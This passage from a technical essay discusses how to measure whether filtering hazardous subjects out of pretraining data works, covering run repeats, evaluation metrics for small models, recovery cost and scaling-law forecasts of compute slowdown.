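*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), which trained models of up to 3.1 billion parameters and used three seeds for most of them, reports that independent repeats are uncommon in pretraining comparisons at that scale. *SPICE* (2026) used one seed per configuration and put the compute into tuning instead, which is reasonable when badly chosen settings are the bigger risk. The arms of a filtering ablation can usually share their settings, so repeat runs are a better use of compute there.

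Repeating a run takes much less compute with a smaller model. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so halving the size allows four times as many runs with the same compute. If the noise stays the same, that cuts the standard error in half. Heineman and colleagues trained all 20 of their billion-parameter models in about 23,000 GPU hours, little more than the 20,000 that Tice and colleagues report for one 6.9-billion-parameter run. More repeats make the small model's result more precise, but they can't show whether the filter's effect changes with model size.

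A developer who can afford four runs at 6.9 billion parameters could train two pairs at that size. A better plan, at about 80 tokens per parameter throughout, would be:

| Parameters | Pairs of runs | Cost, in full-size runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 | 0.4 |
| 3.4 billion | 3 | 1.5 |
| 6.9 billion | 1 | 2.0 |

The ten small pairs give a decent estimate of the noise on each test, and the three medium pairs show whether that noise changes much with size. The developer can then compare the difference within the single large pair to the noise measured at the smaller sizes. Training two pairs at the largest size instead would give a margin of ±4.3 points if the standard deviation were 1 point, and would provide no information about any other size.

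When several filters are compared with one unfiltered baseline, the first repeat run should go to the baseline, because its noise affects every comparison. For k filtered arms, the most efficient split gives the baseline about √k times as many runs as each filtered arm. O'Brien and colleagues compared five filtered arms with one unfiltered model, so one more full run would have been best used to train a second unfiltered model.

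Repeating only the annealing stage takes even less compute, but, like repeating a fine-tuning run, it doesn't measure the noise from pretraining. It would suit the LAMBADA result, because most of that gap appeared during annealing. Three more annealing runs for each of the two models would take 300 billion tokens, a little over half the compute of one full run.

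## Choosing measurements that work on small models

A filter can lower a score only if the unfiltered model has learned something about the subject. Suppose a small unfiltered model answers 28% of 868 four-choice questions correctly. A filter that removed everything about the subject would lower the score to 25%, the level of guessing. But with that many questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of questions alone. The true difference would have to be about 6 points for an 80% chance of a significant result, so the experiment would usually fail to detect the 3-point drop from a perfect filter.

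A larger model would solve the problem at much greater cost. The alternatives are an easier subject and a more sensitive measurement.

### Using an easier subject

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They found question-answering tests useful only at the largest size, because the smaller models did too poorly even without filtering to show whether it had any effect. Even the largest models did badly after training on ordinary web text, so the researchers switched to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

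Models of this size were too weak to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medicine as a proxy domain, a harmless subject that stands in for the hazardous one. They chose medicine because small models can learn some of it, medical exams provide ready-made questions, and biology is a closely related subject that the model should still know after medicine is filtered out. Glarou and Jaggi chose medicine for similar reasons.

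An easy proxy differs from the real target in ways that can affect the result. Rathi and Radford's medical document filter removed 18% of the documents, whereas the target documents probably made up about 1% of O'Brien and colleagues' web text. Filtering out a common subject also removes more harmless text and, at the same miss rate, leaves more target documents behind. Filtering may therefore look worse on medicine than it would on a rarer subject.

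The boundary of the proxy is also partly arbitrary. Rathi and Radford counted virology and human physiology as medicine but not public health, epidemiology or psychiatry, so their filtered models could still train on text about how epidemics spread.

### Multiple-choice accuracy

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model gives the correct option the highest probability. The options are usually letters, so the model can't use its knowledge of the subject unless it can connect the letter B with the second answer in the prompt. Many small models can't do this. *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026) tested 435 small models on 2,000 MMLU questions, and every one scored within 0.25 percentage points of 24.2%. The models always favored the same letter, so their scores reflected only how often that letter was correct. The probabilities they gave the options still varied on all 2,000 questions.

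Accuracy can also stay at chance even when the model handles the format well. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rise in the correct answer's probability does not improve accuracy until that answer becomes more probable than all the others.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with four one-word answers that aren't labeled with letters. On 25 of them, the correct answer is the most common word, so every model picks it. On the other 75, one of the wrong answers is a more common word than the correct answer, and every model gives that wrong answer a probability of 3%. The table shows how larger models might do on those 75 questions.

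| Parameters (invented example) | Probability of the correct answer | Loss on the correct answer | Accuracy on the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.1% | 6.9 | 25% |
| 300 million | 0.4% | 5.5 | 25% |
| 1 billion | 1.6% | 4.1 | 25% |
| 3 billion | 6.4% | 2.7 | 100% |

The correct answer becomes four times as likely at each step, but accuracy doesn't change until the last step. On a real test, models would start to answer different questions correctly at different sizes, so accuracy would rise more gradually. Accuracy can hide a filter's effect in the same way. If an unfiltered billion-parameter model gave the correct answer a probability of 1.6% and the filtered model gave it 0.2%, both would score 25%, but the filtered model's loss on those answers would be 2.1 higher.

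The relative score that Chen and colleagues used, which divides the filtered model's margin over chance by the unfiltered model's, has the same weakness because it is calculated from accuracy. One variant that Qian and colleagues tested compares each model with a perfect score and sets anything below chance to zero:

rescaled score = max(0, (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance))

When scores are rescaled so that chance is zero, setting negative scores to zero can make a model that is only guessing appear to do slightly better than chance. If several runs are guessing on four-option questions, about half will land below 25% by luck. Setting those scores to zero while keeping the positive ones leaves an average above zero.

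### Repairing WMDP-Bio

A model can answer some WMDP-Bio questions from the options alone, and always choosing the longest option scores 46%. When O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B) only the options, the models scored between 50% and 55%.

The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models got right in this way, leaving a "robust" subset of 868. They made a separate subset for cloze scoring, in which the model never sees the options together. They used OpenAI's o3 to find 197 questions that don't work without the options, such as those with "Both A and C" among the answers. Removing these from the full set left 1,076 questions.

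| Filter in pretraining / annealing | All 1,273 questions | The 405 removed | The 868 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist / blocklist | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Blocklist / blocklist + classifier | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The repair is incomplete because a good guesser can still beat 25%. The published totals imply that the three larger models would have scored about 34%, 29% and 27% on the 868 remaining questions without seeing the question text. The relative score therefore depends considerably on the baseline. The model with the blocklist in both stages keeps 53% of the unfiltered model's margin over a 25% baseline, but 35% of its margin over a 30% baseline. The right baseline for a model with 6.86 billion parameters is uncertain, since it may be worse at guessing than the larger ones.

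Removing these questions also seems to have discarded some real signal. The blocklist lowered the score by 24 points on the removed questions but by only 8.5 points on the ones the researchers kept. If the removed questions had needed only test-taking tricks, filtering out biology should hardly have changed the score on them. A model that knows some biology can often pick the one true statement out of four without seeing the question. For a weak model, the scores on both groups are worth reporting, because it may be able to answer only the easier questions.

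### Cloze scoring and the loss on the correct answer

The simplest cloze score is the log-probability of the whole answer, but this favors short answers because every extra token lowers the total. O'Brien and colleagues therefore divided it by the answer's length. Another correction subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question:

score = log P(answer given the question) − log P(answer alone)

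This removes the advantage of common words, which was the obstacle in the invented example. Suppose the common wrong answer has a probability of 3% with or without the question, while the correct answer has 0.05% without it. The correct answer would then score higher even in the smallest model, because the question doubles its probability to 0.1%.

Cloze scoring suits small models because it doesn't require them to match letters to answers. Qian and colleagues compared ways of testing 26 models, each with 2 billion parameters, in four languages. They looked for scores that rose during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. Cloze scoring and the probability of the correct answer worked best for these models. Lettered questions and accuracy became more competitive for models with 7 billion parameters or more.

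The choice of testing setup can reverse a conclusion. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models, trained on different datasets, with two testing setups. The two rankings were largely opposite, and the model that came first in one came last in the other. An experimenter should therefore choose the setup using only the unfiltered model, before seeing any filtered model's scores.

Cloze accuracy still counts only right and wrong answers. The loss on the correct answer, or answer loss, avoids this by ignoring the wrong ones:

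answer loss = −(1 / m) × the sum of log P(each token of the correct answer, given the question and the answer so far)

where m is the number of tokens in the answer. Glarou and Jaggi used this measure on models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. Magnusson and colleagues have evidence that measures of this kind are useful in small experiments. They used small models to predict which of two datasets would produce the better billion-parameter model. Measures based on the probability of the answers predicted this at least as well as accuracy did. On several benchmarks, including MMLU, they were right more than 80% of the time with 0.01% of the larger model's compute.

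A model can lower its answer loss by learning how biologists write, without learning which statements are true. On five of Magnusson and colleagues' ten tests, the measures that helped most at small sizes included the total probability of all the answers, right and wrong. That is fine for choosing a dataset, but it suggests that these measures partly reflect familiarity with the type of text. Experimenters can check by also calculating the loss on wrong answers. If filtering raises both losses equally, the filtered model may have learned less of the subject's vocabulary, and the unfiltered model may have known few of its facts.

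### Loss on held-out text

Researchers can measure loss on subject text at any model size, and they need only documents that the model hasn't seen, not test questions. They use this loss to calculate compute slowdown, which expresses a filter's effect as wasted training compute. Rathi and Radford used PubMed papers for medicine, bioRxiv papers for biology, and arXiv and PhilPapers articles for other subjects. They had Claude Sonnet 4 remove non-medical documents from the medical set and medical documents from the others. Most words in a medical paper are ordinary English, so Rathi and Radford also removed tokens unrelated to each set's subject.

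This measure makes token masking look more effective than it is. A model trained with masking gets no practice at predicting medical tokens, so its loss on medical text would be high even if it had learned what those tokens mean from reading them. Cloze scores and answer loss have the same problem when the answers are medical terms. Multiple-choice questions answered with a letter are fairer because the model has to understand the medical terms but doesn't have to produce them.

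Rathi and Radford also gave their 1.8-billion-parameter models lettered questions, but first trained them on 122,000 multiple-choice examples because the test would otherwise have mostly measured unfamiliarity with the format. This training raised accuracy on similar held-out questions from 23% to 66%. The filtered models then scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, far below the unfiltered model, so the rise in loss was not just a side effect of masking.

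A test set can also make a filter look more effective than it is if the same classifier produced both. Glarou and Jaggi used one classifier both to choose which documents to remove from training and to sort held-out web pages into medical and general test sets. If such a classifier doesn't recognize medical advice in forum posts, the model learns from those posts, but the medical test set contains no similar posts to test what it learned. Similar posts go into the general test set instead, where medical knowledge counts as a retained ability.

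Glarou and Jaggi used a high classifier cutoff to select their medical test set. In a labeled sample, that cutoff caught only 51% of medical documents, so the test set consists of the most obvious ones. They acknowledge that the filter and the test sets may share blind spots. They also tested the models on PubMed papers and medical exams, which their classifier did not select.

O'Brien and colleagues drew their blocklist from a collection that includes the papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions, so their filter may work better on the topics in the test than on other hazardous biology. An experimenter could check for this by leaving a few topics out when building the filter and then testing the filtered model on them.

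### Free answers

A model that does well on exam questions may still be unable to explain the material. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to chat, gave them common health questions and used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge the answers. Token filtering cut the share of correct answers by a factor of 10 to 20, and the shares of relevant and coherent answers by a factor of 3 or 4. For example, when the question was how adults usually get botulism, one filtered model's answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. On general instructions, which served as a control, the filtered models did only slightly worse than the unfiltered one.

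The results depend on the judge's instructions. The judge, Claude, was instructed to count an answer as correct if its statements were true, even if they didn't answer the question. True advice about diet and exercise could therefore count as a correct answer to a question about eye damage from diabetes. A stricter measure would be the share of answers that are both correct and relevant. Ratios such as "10 times less correct" are also unstable when the filtered model is almost never right, so a report should give the percentages as well.

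### Recovery cost

Recovery cost is the amount of further training on the target subject that brings a filtered model up to the unfiltered model's level. If L(D) is the filtered model's loss after D tokens of further training,

recovery cost = the smallest D for which L(D) ≤ the unfiltered model's loss

Glarou and Jaggi trained their models further on PubMed text and measured loss on other PubMed papers. For each model, they used the learning rate and schedule that reached the unfiltered model's loss soonest, as a capable attacker would. A slower setting would have made the filter look stronger than it is.

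Measuring how much further training a model needs to recover can also reveal knowledge that has only been suppressed, as it did with circuit breaking. At 521 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model had a PubMed loss 0.23 higher than the unfiltered model's. They then applied RMU, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal activity on the target subject, and the gap rose to 3.28. But the model with RMU needed only 1.4 times as much further training to recover as the one with filtering alone.

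How quickly a filtered model recovers depends heavily on how recovery is measured. The same filtered model matched the unfiltered model's PubMed loss after about 120,000 tokens. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still hadn't matched the unfiltered model's WMDP-Bio score after 300 million tokens, 2,500 times as many. The two experiments differ in subject, filter and model size, but part of the gap may arise because a model can learn the style of medical papers much faster than the facts in them. Reporting recovery by both text loss and question scores would show how much this matters. A weak unfiltered model also makes recovery look quick, because the filtered model has a smaller gap to close.

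### Tests of retained knowledge

General tests alone can miss damage to subjects close to the one the filter targets. The experimenter needs one test of a near subject, such as biology when the target is medicine or virology, plus tests of distant subjects and general abilities such as reading and writing code.

O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU's high-school and college biology questions as the near test and 53 other subjects as the distant one. They left virology and medical genetics out of both because they overlap with WMDP-Bio. Glarou and Jaggi similarly set aside eight bioRxiv fields close to medicine, such as immunology and microbiology, and used papers from the remaining 18 to measure biology.

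Their 1.03-billion-parameter model shows why the near test matters. Filtering raised its answer loss by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology and 0.03 on other MMLU subjects. Its loss on general web text fell by 0.02. The last two figures alone would have suggested that the filter had almost no side effects. The small improvement on web text is also partly due to the choice of test documents, because they would pass the filter and the filtered model had trained only on such documents.

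Near tests are often too short to detect moderate damage. The MMLU biology questions that both groups used number only 454. For the usual 80% chance of detection,

smallest detectable drop ≈ 2.8 × the standard error of the difference

If two models each answer about half of the 454 questions correctly, the smallest detectable drop is about 9 percentage points. Comparing the models question by question usually makes smaller drops detectable. If one model is right and the other wrong on 20% of the questions, the smallest detectable drop is about 6 points. Differences between training runs would raise both figures.

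Chen and colleagues report "no significant drop" on their harmless tests, but this result is hard to interpret because they don't give the smallest drop they could have detected. If the ±0.4 points they report for WMDP is a standard error and also applies to those tests, the smallest detectable drop would be about 1.6 points, before counting differences between training runs. A stronger approach is to decide in advance how large a drop would matter, say 2 points, and to claim that the filter is harmless only if the whole confidence interval for the drop is below that threshold.

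### Practical ability

All of these tests measure whether a model can recall facts or predict text about the subject, not whether it could help someone choose a method, carry out a long procedure and work out why a step failed. O'Brien and colleagues add that causing harm may also take abilities such as interpreting images and using software tools.

A filtered model could be more capable than its test scores suggest if it has a search tool, or less capable if it scored well on isolated facts but lacked the few that a procedure depends on.

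Small models are of little use for measuring performance on practical tasks, because the unfiltered model would fail almost all of them and the filtered model could hardly score lower. Rathi and Radford similarly report that the available tests either need abilities that appear only in large models or focus on knowledge. An experimenter could use a harmless substitute, such as planning a routine laboratory procedure with a search tool, but only if the unfiltered model sometimes succeeded at it. O'Brien and colleagues' models do not follow instructions and are not strong enough for such a test.

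## Training a series of model sizes and fitting the trend

A pair of models at one size can't show whether a filter's effect grows or shrinks as models get larger. To find out, an experimenter trains a size ladder, a series of increasingly large models built by one recipe, and fits a curve to the results. When testing a filter, the experimenter has to train every arm at every size, because the goal is to forecast the gap between the arms.

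### Building the ladder

Most ladders use about 20 training tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that roughly this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute, and researchers call it "Chinchilla-optimal" after a model from that work. With D = 20N, the standard estimate of training compute becomes

C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

Because compute grows with N², the smaller models add relatively little to the total. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61, 113, 224 and 521 million parameters, then 1.03 and 1.8 billion. By this formula, the five smaller models in an arm together took 42% as much compute as the largest. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues trained seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with three runs at each size below 2 billion and one at each of the two largest.

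Using one recipe doesn't mean using identical settings, because the best learning rate falls as models grow. Rathi and Radford tuned theirs on narrow models and used a scaling rule called μP to carry the settings over to wider ones. Roland and colleagues tried 12 combinations of learning rate and batch size at each of four sizes up to 400 million parameters, and fitted the best learning rates with

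learning rate = 0.311 × N^(−0.308)

Using this formula at 5 billion parameters means extrapolating to a model 12 times larger than any they tuned. Their formula for batch size gives about 2,750 sequences at that size, whereas an earlier group's formula gives about 2,000. If such a rule gets worse with size, the larger models will underperform, and the loss curve will bend for reasons unrelated to the filter. Rathi and Radford had this problem with Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters based on its errors. It left their larger models undertrained, so they switched to an older method, AdamW.

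The data should also differ only in length from one model size to the next. The target subject should make up the same share of the text, the filter should keep the same threshold, and there should be enough text to train the largest model without repetition. Shilov and colleagues took their training text from about 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, but their largest model would need 5.1 billion at 20 tokens per parameter. That run must have either repeated text or used fewer tokens per parameter.

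A fixed ratio has its own drawback. Researchers often describe loss with a formula such as

loss = E + A / N^p + B / D^q

where E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. If D is always 20N, both of the other terms depend only on N, and the fit can't tell how much of the improvement came from a bigger model and how much from more text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) exposes the problem by checking fits along curves of equal compute, where a smaller model gets more tokens.

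The ratio of training tokens to parameters matters for filters because the documents a filter missed may teach a model more in a longer run. Developers now go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. They have trained many open models with fewer than 7 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens or more, which is over 500 per parameter. O'Brien and colleagues used 80. Training a few extra pairs of small models would show whether the ratio changes the filter's effect. A 113-million-parameter model trained at 400 tokens per parameter takes 8% as much compute as a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained at 20.

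Before trusting the fitted curve, the experimenter should fit it without the largest size, write down the filter's predicted effect at that size, and compare the prediction with the result. The test is more convincing if the prediction spans a large increase in compute. Going from 1.03 to 1.8 billion parameters increases compute only threefold. Predicting Roland and colleagues' 5-billion-parameter result from their models of up to 400 million parameters would span an increase of about 160-fold. Neither they nor Rathi and Radford report such a forecast.

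### From a gap in loss to a compute slowdown

The gap in loss between two arms is hard to compare across model sizes because, as Shilov and colleagues point out, lowering the loss from 10 to 9 takes much less compute than lowering it from 3 to 2. Compute slowdown avoids this problem because it is based on how much compute an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the filtered model's loss on the target subject.

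Suppose both arms approach the same floor E as compute C increases:

unfiltered loss = E + a × C^(−α)

filtered loss = E + b × C^(−β)

The exponents α and β determine how fast each loss falls. To find the unfiltered compute C′ that gives the same loss as a filtered run with compute C, set the two expressions equal:

a × C′^(−α) = b × C^(−β)

C′ = (a / b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α)

The slowdown is the compute the filtered model used divided by the compute the unfiltered model needs:

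slowdown = C / C′ = (b / a)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

If β is smaller than α, the filtered model improves more slowly on the target subject, and the slowdown grows with compute. If the exponents are equal, the slowdown is the same at every size. If β is larger, the filtered model catches up with the unfiltered one.

Rathi and Radford call this kind of plot a relative scaling law and cite Held and colleagues (2025) and Shilov and colleagues for the method. They plot the inverse, C′ / C, so a 100-fold slowdown appears as 0.01.

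Here is an invented example. Compute is in multiples of the smallest run. The floor is 1.5, and the other values are a = 1.5, α = 0.15, b = 1.9 and β = 0.12. The ladder covers a 1,000-fold range of compute. The last row is a forecast for a model with 10,000 times the compute of the largest model in the ladder.

| Compute | Unfiltered loss | Filtered loss | Unfiltered compute for the same loss | Slowdown |
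|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.40 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.03 | 2.33 | 52 | 19 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.63 | 1.77 | 82,000 | 121 |

The slowdown rises from 5 to 121 while the gap in loss shrinks from 0.40 to 0.14, so someone who looked only at the loss would wrongly conclude that the filter was becoming less effective.

The fourth column matters most for safety. Even with a 121-fold slowdown, the filtered frontier model predicts target text as well as an unfiltered model trained with 82 times the compute of the largest model in the ladder. When the slowdown grows with scale, filtered models fall further behind their unfiltered twins but still get better at the subject. In a summary of their work, Roland and colleagues also note that their larger models are still better, in absolute terms, than their smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed not to learn.

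### How small errors grow

The forecast depends on the ratio of two small exponents, so a slight error in either one can change it a lot. If the fitted curve is right at the ladder's largest size but β is off by δ, then k orders of magnitude further on, the slowdown is off by a factor of

10^(k × δ / α)

In the example, k is 4 and α is 0.15. An error of 0.01 in β changes the forecast by a factor of 1.8, and an error of 0.02 changes it by a factor of 3.4.

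| β | Slowdown at the ladder's largest size | Forecast slowdown with 10,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 19 | 415 |
| 0.12 | 19 | 121 |
| 0.14 | 19 | 36 |
| 0.16 | 19 | 10 |

In the last row, the filter is losing its effect.

Chance variation between runs would probably not cause errors this large. *Pre-training under infinite compute* found a standard deviation of about 0.008 in the loss of 300-million-parameter models. With that much noise and six sizes spread over a 1,000-fold range, the standard error of β in the example is about 0.001, which would change the forecast by less than 10%. Loss on a small set of target documents may be noisier, but the experimenter can measure that noise at the small sizes.

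A wrong floor distorts the forecast more. In the example, the losses at the two ends of the ladder are 3.00 and 2.03 for the unfiltered arm and 3.40 and 2.33 for the filtered one. If the experimenter assumes a floor of zero and draws a straight line through each pair of points on a log-log plot, the two lines have almost the same slope, and the forecast slowdown is 15 instead of 121.

Intermediate model sizes can reveal an error this large. Halfway up the series, the true filtered loss would be 2.76 and the straight line would predict 2.81, a difference several times larger than the noise. It is harder to distinguish a loss floor of 1.5 from one of 1.4. Training more sizes helps, as does covering a wider range of compute, because the curve flattens as it approaches its floor.

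The two arms may also have different floors. A filtered model can't learn an isolated fact that is absent from its training data, no matter how long it trains. If the filtered floor in the example were 1.7 instead of 1.5, the filtered model could never do better than an unfiltered one trained with 680,000 times the compute of the smallest run. Beyond that level of compute, the slowdown would grow in direct proportion to compute. For a developer, a permanent ceiling on target knowledge is much better than a delay, but the two can look almost the same on a short ladder of model sizes.

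None of the three published ladders includes a floor in its fit. Roland and colleagues say they left it out so they could convert any positive loss into an amount of compute, since a loss below the floor would have no compute equivalent. Leaving out the floor does little harm when the answer lies between two trained sizes, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance, but it becomes a problem when the answer lies outside the trained range.

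### What the published ladders found

The table compares the three ladders. The compute figures use the 6 × N × D rule, and the slowdown is for the target subject at the largest model size.

| | Shilov and colleagues | Rathi and Radford | Roland and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 34 to 254 million | 61 million to 1.8 billion | 50 million to 5 billion |
| Number of sizes | 4 | 6 | 7 |
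| Compute of the largest run (FLOPs) | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²¹ |
| Removed subject | Biology | Medicine | Cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the language Lisp |
| Sizes with a filtered model | Largest only | All | All |
| Slowdown | 20 to 25 | About 30 for document filtering, over 7,000 for token removal | Plotted only |

All of these models used less compute than O'Brien and colleagues' single size, at 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs.

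Shilov and colleagues used their series of model sizes only to convert losses into compute. They trained unfiltered models at four sizes and fitted separate curves for biology, for neighboring subjects such as medicine and chemistry, and for general subjects. They then used these curves to find how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match each of their filtered models, which all had 254 million parameters. An unfiltered model could match the biology loss of the model trained without biology articles using 95% less compute, so that filter caused a 20-fold slowdown. The stricter filter, which also removed the neighboring subjects, raised the reduction to 96%, a 25-fold slowdown.

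The same conversion expresses the filters' effects on other subjects in terms of compute. On neighboring subjects, an unfiltered model could have matched the first filtered model with 7% less compute and the more strictly filtered one with 67% less. On general subjects, it would have needed 10% and 15% more. A developer can compare these figures directly, which is harder with raw losses on three different sets of text. But the study included filtered models at only one size, so it can't show whether any of these figures changes with scale.

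Rathi and Radford trained every arm at every size. Loss on medical text fell more slowly with compute in the filtered arms than in the unfiltered one, so β was smaller than α. The slowdown grew with model size for both their document filter and their token filters. At 1.8 billion parameters, it reached a factor of about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal, which replaces medical tokens with a placeholder.

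They also used slowdown to compare variations of the token filter on ladders of up to 521 million parameters. Starting the filter after 40% of training made it roughly ten times less effective. Randomly flipping some of the classifier's labels, to simulate a worse classifier, also reduced the slowdown. Most of the reduction came from the first few extra errors.

The document filter looks weaker when judged by how much further training it takes to undo. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many tokens of further medical training to catch up as an unfiltered model treated with RMU after pretraining. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many. For every method tested, recovery also took a smaller share of pretraining compute in larger models, so the slowdown can increase with model size even as undoing the filter takes relatively less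 compute.

### The widest ladder

Roland and colleagues covered the widest range of compute, about 10,000-fold. They were testing a method for training one model with removable parts, and compared it with data filtering. Their training data was general web text, code and scientific papers, plus specialist text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. The specialist text added 1% to the total, divided equally among the four subjects. At every model size, they trained an unfiltered model on all the data and a filtered one on only the general and virology text.

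In the paper, the filtered models' training data still included virology, so the series of model sizes shows how the gap changes for the other three subjects. The summary instead describes the larger models as falling further behind on virology when it was removed.

They report a compute ratio calculated from each unfiltered model's training run. They tested the unfiltered model about 100 times during the run and fitted a curve of loss against training step. The compute ratio is the step at which this curve reaches the filtered model's final loss, divided by the step at which it reaches the unfiltered model's final loss. A ratio of 0.5 means that the filtered model's final loss equals the unfiltered model's loss halfway through training, which is a slowdown of 2.

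This method compares models of the same size and needs no other sizes to convert the loss. Its weakness is that a partly trained copy can't be fairly compared with a finished model, but both final losses come from finished runs, so most of the error should cancel in the division.

The compute ratio on the removed subjects fell as the models grew, so the filtered models fell further behind. The ratios on general text and virology stayed about the same. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly improves on any subject by learning how language works in general, which it can learn just as well from other text. Larger models have already learned that, so more of their improvement comes from facts about the subject, which the filtered model is not trained on.

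The ratios at each size appear only in a plot. The closest printed figure comes from a separate check on a 200-million-parameter model, which was trained on general text and then given removable add-ons for the specialist subjects. Models of this kind closely matched the results of filtering at every size. With the add-ons for the removed subjects switched off, the 200-million-parameter model had a compute ratio of 0.61 on those subjects, a slowdown of only 1.6 times.

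That is tiny next to 30 or 7,000, but the studies measured different things. Medicine is common in the training text that Rathi and Radford used. Each specialist subject in the other study added only about 0.25% to the training text, so even the unfiltered model had little chance to learn it. Rathi and Radford also removed words unrelated to medicine from their medical test papers, while Roland and colleagues measured loss on whole documents, where most words are ordinary English. Slowdowns are therefore useful for comparing sizes or filters within one study, but it makes little sense to compare them across studies. Hazardous biology is closer in frequency to the rare subjects than to medicine.

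Roland and colleagues also found that larger filtered models recovered less when trained further on the removed subjects. This is partly because they used about half a million tokens per subject at every size. For the smallest model, that was more than a fifth of the text on the subject in the unfiltered training data, and for the largest it was about 0.2%. A fixed amount of text reasonably represents an attacker with a limited supply, but it makes larger models look more resistant. Rathi and Radford's measure, tokens to full recovery as a share of pretraining, tends to make them look less resistant.

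The arms were also imperfectly matched at every size below 5 billion parameters, because the batches differed in how they mixed text. Chips often have to process a large batch in several parts before the training program updates the model. Those parts could come from different subjects in the unfiltered runs, but in the other arms they all came from the same kind of text. When the team trained an unfiltered 200-million-parameter model with each batch drawn from one kind of text, its compute ratio fell to 0.95 on general text and 0.76 on the specialist subjects, although it had seen all the data.

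This mismatch could make filtering look more harmful to virology than it is. The mismatch probably had little effect on the removed subjects, because in the same check, models with those subjects removed had almost the same ratios either way. At 5 billion parameters, all the arms used the mixed batches, but that size has only one run per arm.

### Checking the 7,000-fold figure

The 7,000-fold slowdown is the most striking number from any of these ladders, and a short calculation shows that it depends on a part of the curve with no reported models. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest and smallest runs in Rathi and Radford's ladder used about

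120 × (1.816 × 10⁹)² ≈ 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOPs

120 × (6.1 × 10⁷)² ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs

Dividing 4.0 × 10²⁰ by 7,000 gives 5.7 × 10¹⁶, about an eighth of what the smallest model used. That amount corresponds to an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. The largest slowdown they could have measured without going below their smallest model is (4.0 × 10²⁰) / (4.5 × 10¹⁷), or about 890.

Rathi and Radford write in their appendix that they found the equivalent compute by "linearly interpolating the log-log plot" of the unfiltered models' losses. Interpolation works between known points, and they do not explain how they extended the line below the smallest one. Their list of model settings includes a 13-million-parameter model, which would have used about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs and would bring the figure within range. But they mention a model of that size only as part of a classifier, and they give 61 million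 parameters as the smallest size in the filtering experiments.

The result is still strong without the extrapolation. If the slowdown was above 890, the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal predicted medical text worse than the 61-million-parameter unfiltered model did. How much worse is less certain, because it depends on the loss curve below the smallest model. The slowdown is about 4,200 if the true curve there is a third steeper than the extrapolated line, and about 2,500 if it is twice as steep. A steeper curve is plausible because a loss curve with a floor is steepest at low compute.

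Training the missing baseline would settle this, and by definition it would take about one seven-thousandth of the compute of the largest run. A series of models used to test a strong filter should include a few unfiltered models much smaller than the smallest filtered one.

Document filtering doesn't have this problem, because a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which is between the training compute of the 224- and 521-million-parameter models. Document filtering is also closer to what developers do, since O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both removed whole documents.

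Suppose a document filter slowed learning of a hazardous subject 30-fold in a model trained with Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. On that subject, the model would match an unfiltered model trained with 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, slightly less compute than GPT-4. If a different type of filter slowed learning 7,000-fold, the model would match an unfiltered one trained with about three times the compute of O'Brien and colleagues' models. Both comparisons assume that the slowdown stops growing at 1.8 billion parameters and that the result for medicine carries over to a hazardous subject. Neither is known, but the gap between the two outcomes shows why the type of filter matters so much.

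### What the fitted curve can't show

A series of models can't be used to detect a change that begins above its largest size. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering may become less effective again in very capable models, which might learn from the few samples the filter misses, and they call for series that extend beyond 7 billion parameters. An early sign would be that the slowdown grows by a smaller factor with each tenfold increase in compute, in which case a straight-line forecast will be too high. With six or seven sizes and one filtered run at most of them, only a pronounced bend in the trend would be visible.

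Even a perfect forecast of loss shows only how well the model will predict text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, notes that scaling laws usually predict loss instead of benchmark scores, and that they can be unreliable because they come from small runs. Meta's team therefore first used a series of runs between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOPs to forecast how much probability the large model would give to correct answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts this probability into accuracy, using the models from those runs and the stronger Llama 2 models.

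The second step can magnify errors from the first. Take an invented four-choice test on which

accuracy = 25% + 75% / (1 + e^(4 × (answer loss − 1.5)))

Models with an answer loss of 3 score 25%, the same as guessing, so a series of such models can't show where accuracy starts to rise. A forecast loss of 1.5 corresponds to an accuracy of 63%, but if the forecast is off by up to 0.2, the accuracy could be anywhere from 48% to 77%.

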